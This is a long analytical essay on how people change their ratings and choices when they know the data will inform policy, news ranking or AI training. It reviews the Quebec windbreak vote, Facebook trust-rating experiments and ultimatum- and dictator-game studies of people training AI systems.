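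For her this is 0.01 × (40 − 25), or 15 cents. Her neighbour thinks the trees are worth only $10, so a yes vote would lose him 15 cents. Both do best by voting honestly, she for and he against, however everyone else votes, which makes the vote strategyproof. Neither can gain by exaggerating, because the only other option is to vote for the outcome they don't want.

If the survey cannot affect anything, saying yes does not make planting more likely, so the neighbour gains nothing from planting by saying it. The neighbour then loses nothing by lying, and might say yes to seem public-spirited.

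The proof requires that respondents care about the outcome, that the authority can make them pay, that the question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project, and that more yes votes never make the project less likely. Each condition removes a particular reason to lie. If payment were voluntary, for instance, the neighbour could vote yes to get the trees and leave others to pay for them. With three options on the ballot, someone might vote for her second choice instead of her favourite because it had a better chance of beating the option she liked least.

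The vote must also affect only the project on the ballot. If the resident suspects that the government will treat a yes to these trees as support for a much more expensive scheme, she may vote against trees she wants. This requirement seriously limits how far the reasoning applies to AI training, because a preference comparison that trains a reward model also changes the scores of many other answers, even though it resembles a two-option vote.

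The same formula shows that when a rater's answer can affect the outcome, she has a reason not to lie but much less reason to make an effort. Fifteen cents is enough to make honesty the better choice, but hardly enough to make anyone spend ten minutes working out what trees are worth to her. If her vote changes the chance by a hundredth as much, honesty is still best, but the reward for thinking is almost nothing.

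Vossler and colleagues tested the theory in Quebec City in 2009 with 220 volunteers, recruited mostly through university mailing lists. Each person voted on 12 proposals to plant trees on farmland, at a personal cost of between 10 and 75 Canadian dollars. The researchers told everyone that they would share the results with policymakers, and randomly assigned people to one of four versions:

- In the clearest paid version, a die picked one of the 12 proposals, and its chance of going ahead equalled its share of yes votes. If it went ahead, everyone paid.
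- Another paid version gave each proposal the same chance, but the researchers drew a poker chip from a bag that held one chip for every vote.
- In the last paid version, people knew that their votes would help to decide whether they paid for a planting, but not how.
- In the unpaid version, the votes had no direct result at all, and any influence would have to come through the policymakers.

Vossler and colleagues used the votes to estimate what people would pay for a typical project, a roadside windbreak 600 metres long and three rows deep. The estimate was C$45.05 in the clearest paid version and C$59.63 in the unpaid one, which is 32% higher. The estimates from the three paid versions did not differ significantly.

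After voting, people said how strongly they believed the authorities would consider their choices. In the unpaid version, 25 of the 55 answered weakly, very weakly or not at all, although they had all heard that policymakers would see the results. When Vossler and colleagues excluded these 25, the remaining 30 no longer differed significantly from any of the paid groups. The overstatement came mainly from people who thought their answers hardly mattered.

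With only thirty people, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. Beliefs were also not randomly assigned, so the people who expected to influence policy might simply have been thriftier. But thriftier people should have offered less in the paid versions too, and there they voted much like people who didn't expect to influence policy.

These survey respondents gave higher values when they thought little depended on their answers, whereas managers gave higher appraisal scores when something did. In both cases, people gave the generous answer when they did not expect to pay for it themselves. A manager avoids a quarrel by being generous with the company's money, and a survey respondent doubts that the bill will ever arrive. Raising the stakes therefore has no fixed effect on ratings, because the effect depends on who bears the consequences of a high one.

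Vossler and colleagues warn that their result on windbreaks, a subject few people have ideological views about, may not carry over to hotly debated subjects, where people hold entrenched views and may see more to gain from an untruthful vote.

### When a label creates more work

A label can also affect the rater herself. Suppose that whenever she marks a chatbot's answer as unsafe, a box opens for her to explain why. She may not know or care what the company does with the label, but she learns within minutes that marking an answer "safe" gets her to the next item sooner.

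In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked emissions figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI system had supposedly read from it. The researchers had written these figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to say whether the figure was correct. The other half also had to type in the right figure whenever they said it was wrong. The researchers scored everyone on seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

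People who had to supply the right figure reported fewer errors, as the researchers had predicted, and accepted more wrong suggestions. But the researchers call this only a "weak tendency" to avoid work. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work, at 68% against 66%, because people also flagged fewer correct figures as wrong. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as age and time spent on the task. The abstract stresses the acceptance of incorrect suggestions, which makes the harm sound greater than the results suggest.

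Saving effort may not be the whole explanation either. Someone who has to type in the right figure must first find it, and may then see that the suggestion was correct. That would explain the drop in false alarms even if no one was trying to save effort. The missed errors are harder to explain this way.

A bonus did not make participants more careful either. Half of them could win £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate tenth, but they were no more accurate than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but many participants seem to have lacked knowledge more than effort. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, such as which emissions a company is supposed to count.

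Even a weak tendency deserves some attention, because everyone on the project has the same reason to prefer the label that takes less work. Collecting more labels will average out random mistakes but not a shared bias towards "correct" or "safe". The researchers suggest splitting the job, so that one group judges the suggestions and another corrects the ones the first group rejects. Both labels then take the judges the same amount of work, and nobody has to hide anything from them.

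### What a company gives up by hiding the use

A company that fears strategic answers might not tell raters how their ratings will be used. This would keep raters from deliberately steering the decision, but they might also take less care or stop minding whether their answers are true.

When raters aren't told how their labels will be used, the risk that they take less care depends on what they assume. Chandler and Kapelner's control workers, who were told nothing about the purpose, were about as accurate as those who knew they were helping cancer researchers. Accuracy fell only among workers who knew that their labels would not be used. Leaving out the purpose may therefore do little harm, at least for simple tasks, as long as raters still assume that somebody wants the labels and will look at them. If they decide that nobody does, they may become less accurate, like the workers who were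 told their labels would go unused. The doubters in the Quebec study came to a similar conclusion even though the researchers had told them who would see the results.

Secrecy may not stop people from thinking strategically either. In the paid version that hid the voting rule, 13 of 52 people said they had considered how others might vote, compared with 7 of 58 under the clearest rule. The difference is not statistically significant, and some of these people may have been trying to be considerate rather than strategic, but it offers no sign that hiding the rule made votes more sincere. The average values were about the same under both rules, but there was about 50% more unexplained variation in what people seemed willing to pay when the rule was hidden. In the poker-chip version, whose rule was public but harder to follow, the increase was about 70%, so a confusing rule may add as much noise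 as a hidden one.

When raters have no stake in the answer, as in marking cells, hiding how their ratings will be used gains almost nothing because there is little steering to prevent. When they do have a stake, a company could tell them that it will check and use their work, and withhold only the details that would let them aim at a particular result. None of these experiments tried that combination. New York's 2011 ban on re-marking exams came close, because teachers still knew that diplomas depended on their marks but could no longer re-mark exams that had fallen just short of passing.

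## Trust ratings of news sites said to feed Facebook's ranking

Many people hold strong opinions about news sites, though few do about windbreaks or the centres of cells. A Republican who learns that her ratings will affect what Facebook shows can overstate her trust in Fox News and understate her trust in CNN, and a Democrat can do the opposite. Vossler and colleagues thought their windbreak result might not carry over to contested subjects like this one.

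In *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested whether people would skew their trust ratings of news sites to influence Facebook's ranking. They told half of a large group of Americans that their ratings would go to Facebook, and told the other half nothing about how the ratings would be used.

### The plan and the experiment

In 2018 Facebook announced that it would ask users whether they knew a news source and, if so, how much they trusted it. Walsh's *Crowdsourced ratings of online news quality may actually work* reports that David Rand, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told a reporter the plan would never work. He and Gordon Pennycook then checked by asking about 1,000 people to rate 60 news sources, and later ran a second survey on a nationally representative sample. Supporters of both parties strongly distrusted the fake and heavily partisan sites, and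 the public's ratings correlated at about 0.9 with those of professional fact-checkers. Nieman Lab quotes their finding that, with Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, every mainstream outlet scored higher than every fake or heavily partisan site, with one exception in the first survey.

Those people were answering an academic survey and had no reason to think their ratings would affect any site, whereas users of a real rating system would know that theirs did. Ziv Epstein of the MIT Media Lab joined Pennycook and Rand to test whether that knowledge would undermine the result.

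They recruited 1,130 people through Lucid, an online supplier of survey respondents, and 984 finished. The sample matched the country on age, gender, ethnicity and region. When forced to choose, 56% preferred the Democratic Party and 44% the Republican.

Each person saw 30 web addresses, drawn at random from a list of 89. Ten were mainstream outlets, such as cnn.com and foxnews.com. Ten were "hyper-partisan" sites, which cover real events in a misleading way, such as breitbart.com and dailykos.com. Ten were sites that mostly publish outright falsehoods. People said whether they recognised each site and how much they trusted it (not at all, barely, somewhat, a lot or entirely).

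The informed half read at the start that the overall results, "but not any individual's responses", would determine which sources were relatively trustworthy, and that the researchers would share those results with Facebook. The goal was for Facebook to show content from highly trusted sites to more people.

### How much harm the result excludes

The notice made almost no difference to discernment. On a scale of 1 to 5, mainstream sites averaged about 2.64 and all other sites about 1.90. Epstein and colleagues report a gap of 0.743 points in their preprint, which gives the full statistics. The gap was 0.024 points smaller in the informed group than in the control group, with a standard error of 0.054 (p = 0.655). Average trust barely changed either, so there was no sign of the leniency that managers show when their ratings affect pay.

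A high p-value doesn't prove that the notice had no effect, because a small or noisy study can miss a large one. A 95% confidence interval is more informative, since it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well:

$$-0.024 \pm 1.96 \times 0.054 \approx -0.13 \text{ to } +0.08$$

The gap in the control group was about 0.755 points, so the interval excludes a loss of more than about 17% of the public's discernment, but not a loss of 10%. If everyone else answered as before, at most about 17 in 100 informed raters could have stopped caring about quality and given good and bad sites the same average rating. Gaming on the scale that Facebook's critics feared would have been detectable.

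Discernment is an average over many sites, however, so it can stay the same even when the ratings of individual sites change. If a Republican raises Fox News by a point and lowers CNN by a point, her average for mainstream sites doesn't change. Comparing the public's ratings with fact-checkers' ratings site by site is a better way to detect such shifts. Eight professional fact-checkers had rated 60 of the sites for the earlier study, as *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* describes. With the two parties weighted equally, the correlation with the fact-checkers' ratings was 0.868 for the control group and 0.877 for the informed group.

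This high correlation is reassuring, but it mostly reflects the large divide between mainstream sites and the rest. Rand told Walsh that the correlation in the earlier study was 0.9 because neither the public nor the professionals trusted the fake and hyper-partisan sites. Two mainstream outlets could swap places without changing the correlation much, although the swap would matter a great deal to both of them.

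The results are also less precise for each party separately. The preprint's regression implies that the gap shrank by about 0.07 points among Republicans, from about 0.53, and grew by about 0.02 among Democrats. Republicans' correlation with the fact-checkers fell from 0.726 to 0.686, while Democrats' stayed at about 0.88. None of these changes is statistically significant. But the estimated difference between the parties has a standard error of 0.10, nearly twice that of the main result, so the study could have missed a fairly serious loss of discernment in one party.

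The preprint gives two p-values for that difference, 0.399 in the text and 0.360 in the table. The table is right, because dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a t-value of −0.91, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.36. The value in the text matches the p-value for average trust, so it is probably a copying mistake, and the conclusion is the same with either value.

### More partisan answers

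The notice seems to have made the ratings more partisan. Epstein and colleagues found that polarisation between Democrats and Republicans, averaged across the 89 sites, was larger in the informed group (t(88) = 2.14, p = 0.035).

Epstein and colleagues do not report the increase in polarisation in points on the trust scale, but dividing the t-value of 2.14 by the square root of 89 gives 0.23, so the average increase was a little under a quarter of the standard deviation of the changes across sites. If those changes followed a bell curve, polarisation rose at about 59% of the sites and fell at the rest. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the notice increased polarisation "slightly". That word is missing from their 2019 draft abstract and from the published one, and a reader who sees only the published abstract could easily imagine a larger effect.

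Even this small increase calls for caution. Epstein and colleagues registered their main tests before collecting the data but added this one afterwards. Unlike the main regressions, it doesn't account for the same people having rated many of the 89 sites. It treats each site as separate evidence, so if a few strong partisans landed in the informed group by chance, they would have raised polarisation on many sites at once. Random noise also increases measured polarisation, because the measure can't be negative. Two parties with identical opinions of a site will still produce slightly different averages in any sample, so if the notice only made people answer more erratically, measured polarisation would rise.

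If the increase is real, the obvious explanation is strategic misreporting, which Epstein and colleagues favour. But the notice may also have changed how people read the question. Someone who has just read that trust ratings will decide what Facebook shows may take "How much do you trust this site?" to mean something close to "Should Facebook show it to more people?" A Democrat who trusts Fox News's weather forecasts may honestly answer those two questions differently.

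Much of the study's value depends on this weak test, because the preprint reports no check that people read or believed the notice. If polarisation really rose, people noticed that their answers would matter and were still discerning, which is encouraging for Facebook's plan. But if the rise was due to chance, they may have stayed discerning only because they skimmed the notice.

### When partisan bias cancels out

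Epstein and colleagues argue that answers became more partisan without changing discernment because the two parties' biases were about equal and opposite, so they cancelled in the average. Partisan answers also cancelled in the earlier invented ratings by groups X and Y when the groups were equal in size, but equal size alone does not guarantee this.

Suppose a misleading site takes the side of political group X. Answering honestly, group X gives it 2.6 on average and group Y gives it 1.6. If X's members make up a share *s* of the raters and each adds *a* points to help the site, while each member of Y subtracts *b* points to hurt it, the site's average moves by:

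$$\text{shift} = s \times a - (1 - s) \times b$$

When the two groups are the same size and exaggerate by the same amount, the two terms are equal, so the shift is zero. The table compares this case with others. A reputable local paper averages 2.3 in every case because neither group has any reason to exaggerate its rating.

| Case | X's rating | Y's rating | X's share of raters | Misleading site's average |
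|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, equal groups | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1/2 | 2.10 |
| Both exaggerate by 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1/2 | 2.10 |
| Honest, X larger | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2/3 | 2.27 |
| Both exaggerate by 0.6, X larger | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2/3 | 2.47 |
| X cares more | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1/2 | 2.45 |
| Only X recognises the site | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1/2 | 2.40 |

In the last three rows, the misleading site overtakes the local paper. When X is larger, its members' ratings outweigh both Y's opinions and Y's exaggeration. When X cares more, it exaggerates by 0.9 points and Y by only 0.2. When only X recognises the site, Y's members rate it honestly because they don't know they have a reason to exaggerate.

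A platform can correct for unequal group sizes by averaging each group separately and then taking the midpoint, which brings the fourth row back to 2.10. Epstein and colleagues did this when they compared the public with the fact-checkers. Their sample was split 56 to 44, so even without this step, exaggeration of 0.6 points on each side would move a site's average by only 0.07. But weighting the groups equally does not correct for unequal motivation or knowledge. The platform also has to know which division matters and which side each rater is on. That is fairly easy with two large American parties, but much harder for a company whose raters disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be.

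Another problem is that ratings cannot go below 1. In the second row, group Y has already reached that limit, so disliking the site more would not lower its rating. In the real study, the hyper-partisan and fake sites averaged only 1.90, so many people must have chosen "not at all". They could not lower their ratings further, but a supporter who honestly trusted such a site "barely" could add three points. The cancelling is therefore least reliable for the sites that a platform most wants to demote.

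This study provides only weak evidence that the biases were equal. Polarisation cannot show it, because the distance between the parties grows by 0.2 points whether each side moves by 0.1 or one side moves by 0.2. It is better evidence that the notice did not change discernment significantly more in one party than in the other, but that comparison is imprecise (standard error 0.10). The data are consistent with either equal and opposite biases or a modest imbalance.

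### From a survey to a real platform

Epstein and colleagues conclude that gaming "may not pose such a serious problem" for systems like the one Facebook proposed. The strength of this conclusion depends on how closely their survey resembled such a system.

The researchers, not Facebook, ran the survey. They told people that they would share the results and what they hoped Facebook would do with them, which is weaker than a message from Facebook itself. The 2019 draft abstract accurately says the ratings would be shared "to help inform ranking algorithms", but the published abstract says the responses "would inform" them. Epstein and colleagues accept that people might inflate their ratings more if the platform asked, but reply that the inflation would still cancel if it was symmetric between the parties. Stronger incentives could make it less symmetric, though, if supporters of one party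 care more about what Facebook shows.

People also knew that only the pooled results would count. Each site received roughly 330 ratings across the two groups, so one person changing an answer from "not at all" to "entirely" would have moved the site's average by about 0.01 points. Raters therefore had little reason to lie. This makes the experiment a more realistic test of Facebook's plan, since a platform would pool even more ratings, but the result is less relevant to a labelling project in which two or three raters judge each item.

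Participants recognised only 30% of the sites they saw and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest. The preprint's analysis shows no sign that the notice did more damage to ratings of familiar sites than to ratings of unfamiliar ones (p = 0.769). A difference might have been expected, because people often won't know which party an unfamiliar site helps, which makes its rating difficult to game.

Much of the difference between the ratings of good and bad sites also comes from unfamiliarity. When Epstein and colleagues took account of whether people recognised a site, the gap between mainstream and other sites fell from 0.743 to 0.335 points. Facebook's original plan would have counted only the people who knew a site, and Rand called this "a terrible idea" in his interview with Walsh. The people who know a fringe site tend to be those who sought it out. Under that plan, Facebook would discard group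 Y's ratings in the invented example and keep group X's. But counting everyone also gives low scores to good but little-known outlets, so Epstein and colleagues suggest showing people sample articles before they rate.

The most important difference between the survey and many real systems is that the researchers chose the raters and the sites. Epstein and colleagues argue that most Americans don't care enough about politics to lie for it, and that most people dislike lying anyway. That argument is sensible for a random sample, where the few people who care a great deal give only a small share of the ratings, but it is poor for a system that anyone can join. Rand told Walsh that a system that lets users rate whatever they like "can be easily gamed", and gave the example of a television host who urges his viewers every night to vote for his show.

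Later work by some of the same researchers keeps this condition. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers judge the headlines and opening lines of 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles, and their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.62 on average. Politically balanced groups of a dozen or so workers agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The experiment extends the finding about the public's judgment from whole sites to single articles, which are harder to judge. It does not test gaming again, because it varied whether workers saw the publisher's name, not what they knew about how their ratings would be used. On gaming, Allen and colleagues rely on the 2020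 experiment and on the argument that partisan bias cancels out.

Allen and colleagues caution that the argument may not hold outside America, whose two parties are about the same size. Elsewhere, they say, a majority might certify falsehoods about a minority. They also warn that systems in which people choose what to rate could be more open to coordinated attacks. X uses such a system for its fact-check notes, which volunteers write and rate. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that if 5–20% of raters acted in bad faith, they could suppress helpful notes they had targeted. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) describes a possible defence from the technology site Slashdot, which assigned users things to assess instead of letting them choose. A partisan on such a site can still answer dishonestly,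 but only about the items she is assigned.

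## Bargaining choices that people believe will train an AI

Partisans skew their ratings of news sites in opposite directions, so much of their bias can cancel out. But if people all adjust their answers in the same direction, collecting more answers will not remove the shift. This could happen when people try to teach an AI system fairness, since most would probably like it to treat them fairly. Since 2023, Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have looked for this kind of shift by telling some people, but not others, that their choices in a bargaining game will train an AI.

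In the ultimatum game, two people have $10 to divide. The proposer suggests a split, and if the responder accepts it, each gets the suggested amount. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who rejects an offer of $2 therefore gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers of less than about $3. One prominent explanation is that low offers make them angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

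Rejecting a $2 offer can also teach an AI proposer that $2 is too little, if the AI learns from which offers people accept. The responder loses the $2 by rejecting it, so the game can show whether people care enough about what an AI learns to give up money for it.

### Paying to teach an AI fairness

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. In the first experiment, each participant played the responder for 24 rounds, which took about six minutes. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people, and they ranged from $1 to $6. The researchers counted offers of up to $3 as unfair and the rest as fair.

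The researchers randomly assigned 110 participants to a training group and 103 to a control group. Everyone heard that there would be a follow-up session within a few weeks. Only the training group heard that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in that session. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round.

The training group rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01), but no more of the fair ones (p = 0.58). The t-value for the unfair offers was 2.62, which gives a rough idea of the size of the shift in standard deviations:

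$$d \approx t \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}} = 2.62 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{110}+\frac{1}{103}} \approx 0.36$$

This is slightly larger than the average shift in job appraisals, which Jawahar and Williams estimate at 0.25 standard deviations before correcting for noise and about a third of a standard deviation after. But with only about 100 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

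The trainers may have rejected low offers to earn more in the follow-up. At the end, the researchers drew one round at random and paid a bonus of 5% of what the participant had earned in it, and they promised 15% in the follow-up. Rejecting a $2 offer therefore cost 10 cents if that round was drawn, and less than half a cent on average. If the rejections led the AI to offer $5 instead of $2 next time, a round against it would be worth 75 cents instead of 30. Kool gave this explanation of the first experiment to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, saying that people realise they can give up a little now and "cash in" later.

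The second experiment tested this explanation by adding a group with nothing to gain, 107 people who trained an AI that only other participants would meet. Another 127 people trained an AI that they would meet themselves, and 101 were controls. The table shows how much more often each training group rejected offers than its control group, in standard deviations converted from the reported t-values as before.

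| Training group | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, AI they would meet | 0.36 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Experiment 2, AI they would meet | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 2, AI only others would meet | 0.69 | 0.29 |

People who trained an AI for strangers rejected unfair offers about as often as people who trained one for themselves (p = 0.69). Self-interest clearly wasn't necessary for these rejections, but it may have contributed, since the groups were too small to rule out a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

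The results for fair offers are less consistent. In the second experiment, both training groups also rejected more fair offers than the controls did, but almost all of the difference came from offers of $4. They accepted $5 and $6 as readily as the controls, so they were not rejecting offers indiscriminately. An offer of $4 leaves the proposer with $6, and people who think they are setting an example may hold out for an even split. In the first experiment, though, the training group accepted $4 as often as the controls did. Both comparisons in the second experiment also rely on the same 101 controls. If these people were unusually willing to accept low offers, both training groups would look stricter than they were, on unfair offers as well as $4 ones.

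Treiman and colleagues point out that people who trained an AI for strangers may have expected others to train one for them in return. TRIADS describes another version of the experiment, not included in the 2023 paper, in which nobody in the study would ever meet the trained AI. The results were again very similar. This makes reciprocity an unlikely explanation, but the behaviour more puzzling, because training an AI to be fair helps nobody if it never makes anyone an offer. Either people wanted the AI to be fair on principle, or they were not thinking much about what it would do.

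The stakes were very small. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a press release about later experiments, says fairness cost players "a few bucks", but in the 2023 experiments the dollar amounts appeared only on the screen. If each amount came up equally often, a participant who rejected every unfair offer lowered her expected bonus by 5 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, and that people might stop paying to teach the AI if it cost them enough. The experiments show that people will pay a few cents to make an AI fairer, a much weaker claim than the paper's title might suggest.

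### After the training had stopped

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with about 200 to 300 participants. In all five, people changed how they bargained in order to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from it themselves.

The two papers may well share participants, so it would be a mistake to count these five and the two from 2023 as seven independent confirmations. The 2024 series includes the same two designs, with one group training an AI for itself and another for other people. A footnote in the 2023 paper mentions a follow-up session whose results it leaves out, and results from follow-up sessions are among the main findings of the 2024 paper.

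In the earlier design, only the training group saw the webcam picture, so an observation cue could have caused the shift. A later experiment removed the picture, and people who were training an AI still gave up money to make it fairer, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The picture therefore did not cause the whole effect. Participants may still have felt watched, though, because anyone who hears that an AI is learning from her choices knows they are being recorded.

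Participants returned two or three days later for a follow-up session. The researchers told them that they were no longer training an AI, and they played again. Those who had trained one in the first session kept playing in the new way they had adopted then. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit.

Five or six minutes is a short time to form a habit, and other explanations fit too. After rejecting a dozen low offers, a person may have settled on a view of what counts as a decent one. She may want to be consistent with her earlier choices, or she may not believe that the training has stopped. Under all of these explanations except the last, she is no longer trying to teach the AI. Rejecting a low offer in the second session cost money and did not teach the AI anything, so a person who had rejected low offers only to teach it should have gone back to accepting them.

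Persistence also matters for how researchers test raters. Suppose a researcher asks people to rate chatbot answers for training, and a few days later asks the same people to rate answers for a survey that won't be used for training. If they keep answering as they did the first time, the two sets of ratings will look alike, and she will wrongly conclude that knowing about the training made no difference. To avoid this, she would need a separate group for each purpose. A company that moves raters from training work to surveys of user opinion faces the same problem, because the raters may still answer as if they were training an AI.

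### When accepting was the profitable lesson

In the experiments so far, selfish and fair-minded participants had the same reason to reject a low offer, at least when they expected to meet the AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated selfishness from fairness by changing the AI's role. Across three experiments, they told some participants that their choices would train an AI to respond to offers instead of making them. In the follow-up session, the AI would receive offers from the participants themselves or from other people.

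Suppose a participant is offered $2 and expects to face the AI herself in a follow-up session. If she accepts, she earns $2 now and the AI learns to accept low offers, so she can later offer it $2 and keep $8. If she rejects, she earns nothing from this round and the AI learns to reject low offers. Accepting is therefore better for her in both sessions.

People still rejected unfair offers when accepting them had become the better investment. If the earlier trainers had been investing in better offers, people in their position should have switched to accepting low ones. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

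This is good evidence against selfish calculation, but deliberate choices do not have to be selfish. A participant could decide after careful thought that AI systems should reject greedy offers, even if she loses money by rejecting one now and again next week when the AI rejects her own. Other participants may have wanted the profit but failed to notice that they now had to accept low offers to get it, since noticing this required imagining themselves as the proposer.

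The researchers also did not tell participants in the 2023 experiments how the AI would learn from their choices. As Treiman and colleagues note, it might have used those choices to increase its own winnings, to reduce participants' winnings or to make fair offers. People who think the AI is trying to maximise its winnings have a strong reason to reject low offers, because rejections make those offers unprofitable, while people who think it already aims to be fair have less reason to give up money to teach it. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would become more punitive if they knew the AI was maximising its own rewards, but this remains a prediction.

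By 2024, Kool was less confident that people were making calculated choices. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives, and he told WashU that the experiment might simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he said. If he is right, the words "train AI" reminded participants of fairness more than they prompted them to teach the AI. Similarly, a rater who hears the word "training" might treat "how good is this answer?" as a more moral question without ever thinking about how the model will use her score.

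### Notices that most people skip

People usually learn from a consent notice that a company will train an AI on their behaviour, and they often click past such notices. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested how these notices affect the way people play. Kool's CDM Lab lists the paper as submitted, so its results are more provisional than the earlier ones.

In the first of two experiments, the researchers varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who had heard nothing about AI training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers.

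This makes an observation cue less plausible as the main explanation for the whole series. The people who opted in knew an AI would learn from their choices. If feeling watched were enough to change behaviour, those who skipped the details should have changed theirs too.

But people chose whether to read the consent notice. Those who read it may be more conscientious than others, or care more about fairness, and might have rejected more low offers even without reading it. The behaviour of the people who did not read it gives some evidence about whether this is so. In the invented example below, a quarter of the people who get the chance to read the notice do so, and people who have heard nothing about training reject 50% of unfair offers.

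| If the truth is that... | Readers reject | Non-readers reject | Everyone with the option rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading makes people stricter | 62% | 50% | 53% |
| Readers were stricter to begin with | 62% | 46% | 50% |

Readers look the same in both rows, but in the second row the strictest people have chosen to read, so the remaining non-readers must reject less often than the unaware group. Treiman and colleagues found that non-readers and unaware people behaved similarly, which fits the first row better but is not decisive, because a dip of four points is easy to miss. The last column gives a more dependable test. Chance decides who gets the option to read, so if everyone with the option rejects more offers on average than everyone without it, self-selection cannot be the reason.

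The second experiment compared brief and detailed notices. People spent about as long on each, and their behaviour changed by about the same amount. Presumably most people skimmed the detailed notice, or the main point alone was enough to change their behaviour. Either way, a company cannot expect to avoid the shift by shortening its notice. The experiment does not settle whether people who read notices differ from those who don't, because it varied the length of the text and not who read it. In the earlier experiments, however, everyone in the training group received the message in the instructions and again in every round, and the group as a whole became stricter, so the effect is not confined to the kind of person who reads notices.

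Together, these results suggest that people must take in how their choices will be used before that knowledge affects what they choose, and that telling them once may not be enough. This makes it more plausible that people in the Facebook experiment barely changed their trust ratings because they had skimmed the notice.

If few people read the notice, the data would mix a minority who answered as trainers with a majority who answered as usual, without showing who was in which group. The average rises by only three points in the first row of the table, which a developer might miss. If readers and non-readers also differ in age or education, the developer might mistake the effect of reading the notice for a difference between generations or social classes.

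### Trainers who share the influence

Another research group ran similar experiments with the dictator game, and the results reflect less well on people. In this game, one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Nobody can punish an unfair split by rejecting it, so the only way to set a fair example is to give money away.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had people play dictator games online and used their choices to train an algorithm. Some participants knew that this training would affect the earnings of a later group, called a "future generation". These participants divided the money more equally, but only if the algorithm's future choices could also harm the participants themselves.

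This seems to contradict the ultimatum experiments, where people who trained an AI for strangers were as strict as people who trained one for themselves. The difference between the games may explain it. When someone receives an insulting offer, anger already inclines her to reject it, and wanting to train a fair AI gives her another reason to do so. A dictator who wants to set a good example has to act against her own interest without anger to motivate her. If that is the reason, people are willing to teach an AI fairness when that means doing what they already feel like doing, and otherwise want some personal stake. This would also fit Kool's suggestion that the ultimatum experiments brought out an existing tendency.

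The personal stake could affect people's choices through more than self-interest. Someone who might face an algorithm's decisions may find it easier to imagine what a selfish algorithm would do to others.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), the same researchers changed the source of the training data so that some participants had a large influence on the algorithm and others shared that influence with more people. Participants with less influence made more selfish choices. A revised version, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Pivotality*, rules out a change in incentives as the explanation and argues that large datasets give people an excuse for selfishness.

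Contributing only a small share of a large dataset is an excuse rather than a good reason, because that share can still have large consequences. A rater who provides a thousandth of the data for a model with a million users has as much influence as the sole trainer of a model with a thousand users. But the first rater is likely to think that one answer in a thousand makes no difference.

The ultimatum results may apply less to large projects. A participant who hears that her choices will train an AI, and that she will meet it next week, can easily assume that it will learn mainly from her. If people take less care to set an example when they have less influence, the shift would be weaker among raters who know they are part of a large workforce. Low pivotality would then discourage well-meant teaching as well as strategic misreporting, and answers would be closer to what people would choose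 if no model were learning from them.

### What the AI would learn

Whether stricter choices make for a worse AI depends on what the developer wants it to learn. Suppose an AI proposer learns how often people accept each offer, and then makes the offer that earns it the most. It earns the rest of the $10 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise:

$$\text{average earnings} = (10 - \text{offer}) \times \text{share of people who accept}$$

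The acceptance rates below are invented. The only difference between ordinary players and trainers is that trainers reject more offers of $3.

| Offer | Ordinary players accept | AI expects to earn | Trainers accept | AI expects to earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 75% | $5.25 | 55% | $3.85 |
| $4 | 85% | $5.10 | 85% | $5.10 |
| $5 | 97% | $4.85 | 97% | $4.85 |

An AI that learned from ordinary players would offer $3, while one that learned from trainers would offer $4. Against ordinary players, offering $4 instead of $3 earns the AI 15 cents less per game on average but raises the players' average earnings from $2.25 to $3.40. The trainers seem to have wanted a fairer AI and they got one, though the developer may complain that the data don't reflect what people will accept.

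The same shift is more likely to do harm if the AI is a responder that copies its trainers, as in the 2025 experiments. It will reject 45% of $3 offers, while the people it bargains for would reject only 25%, so it will lose them deals they would have accepted.

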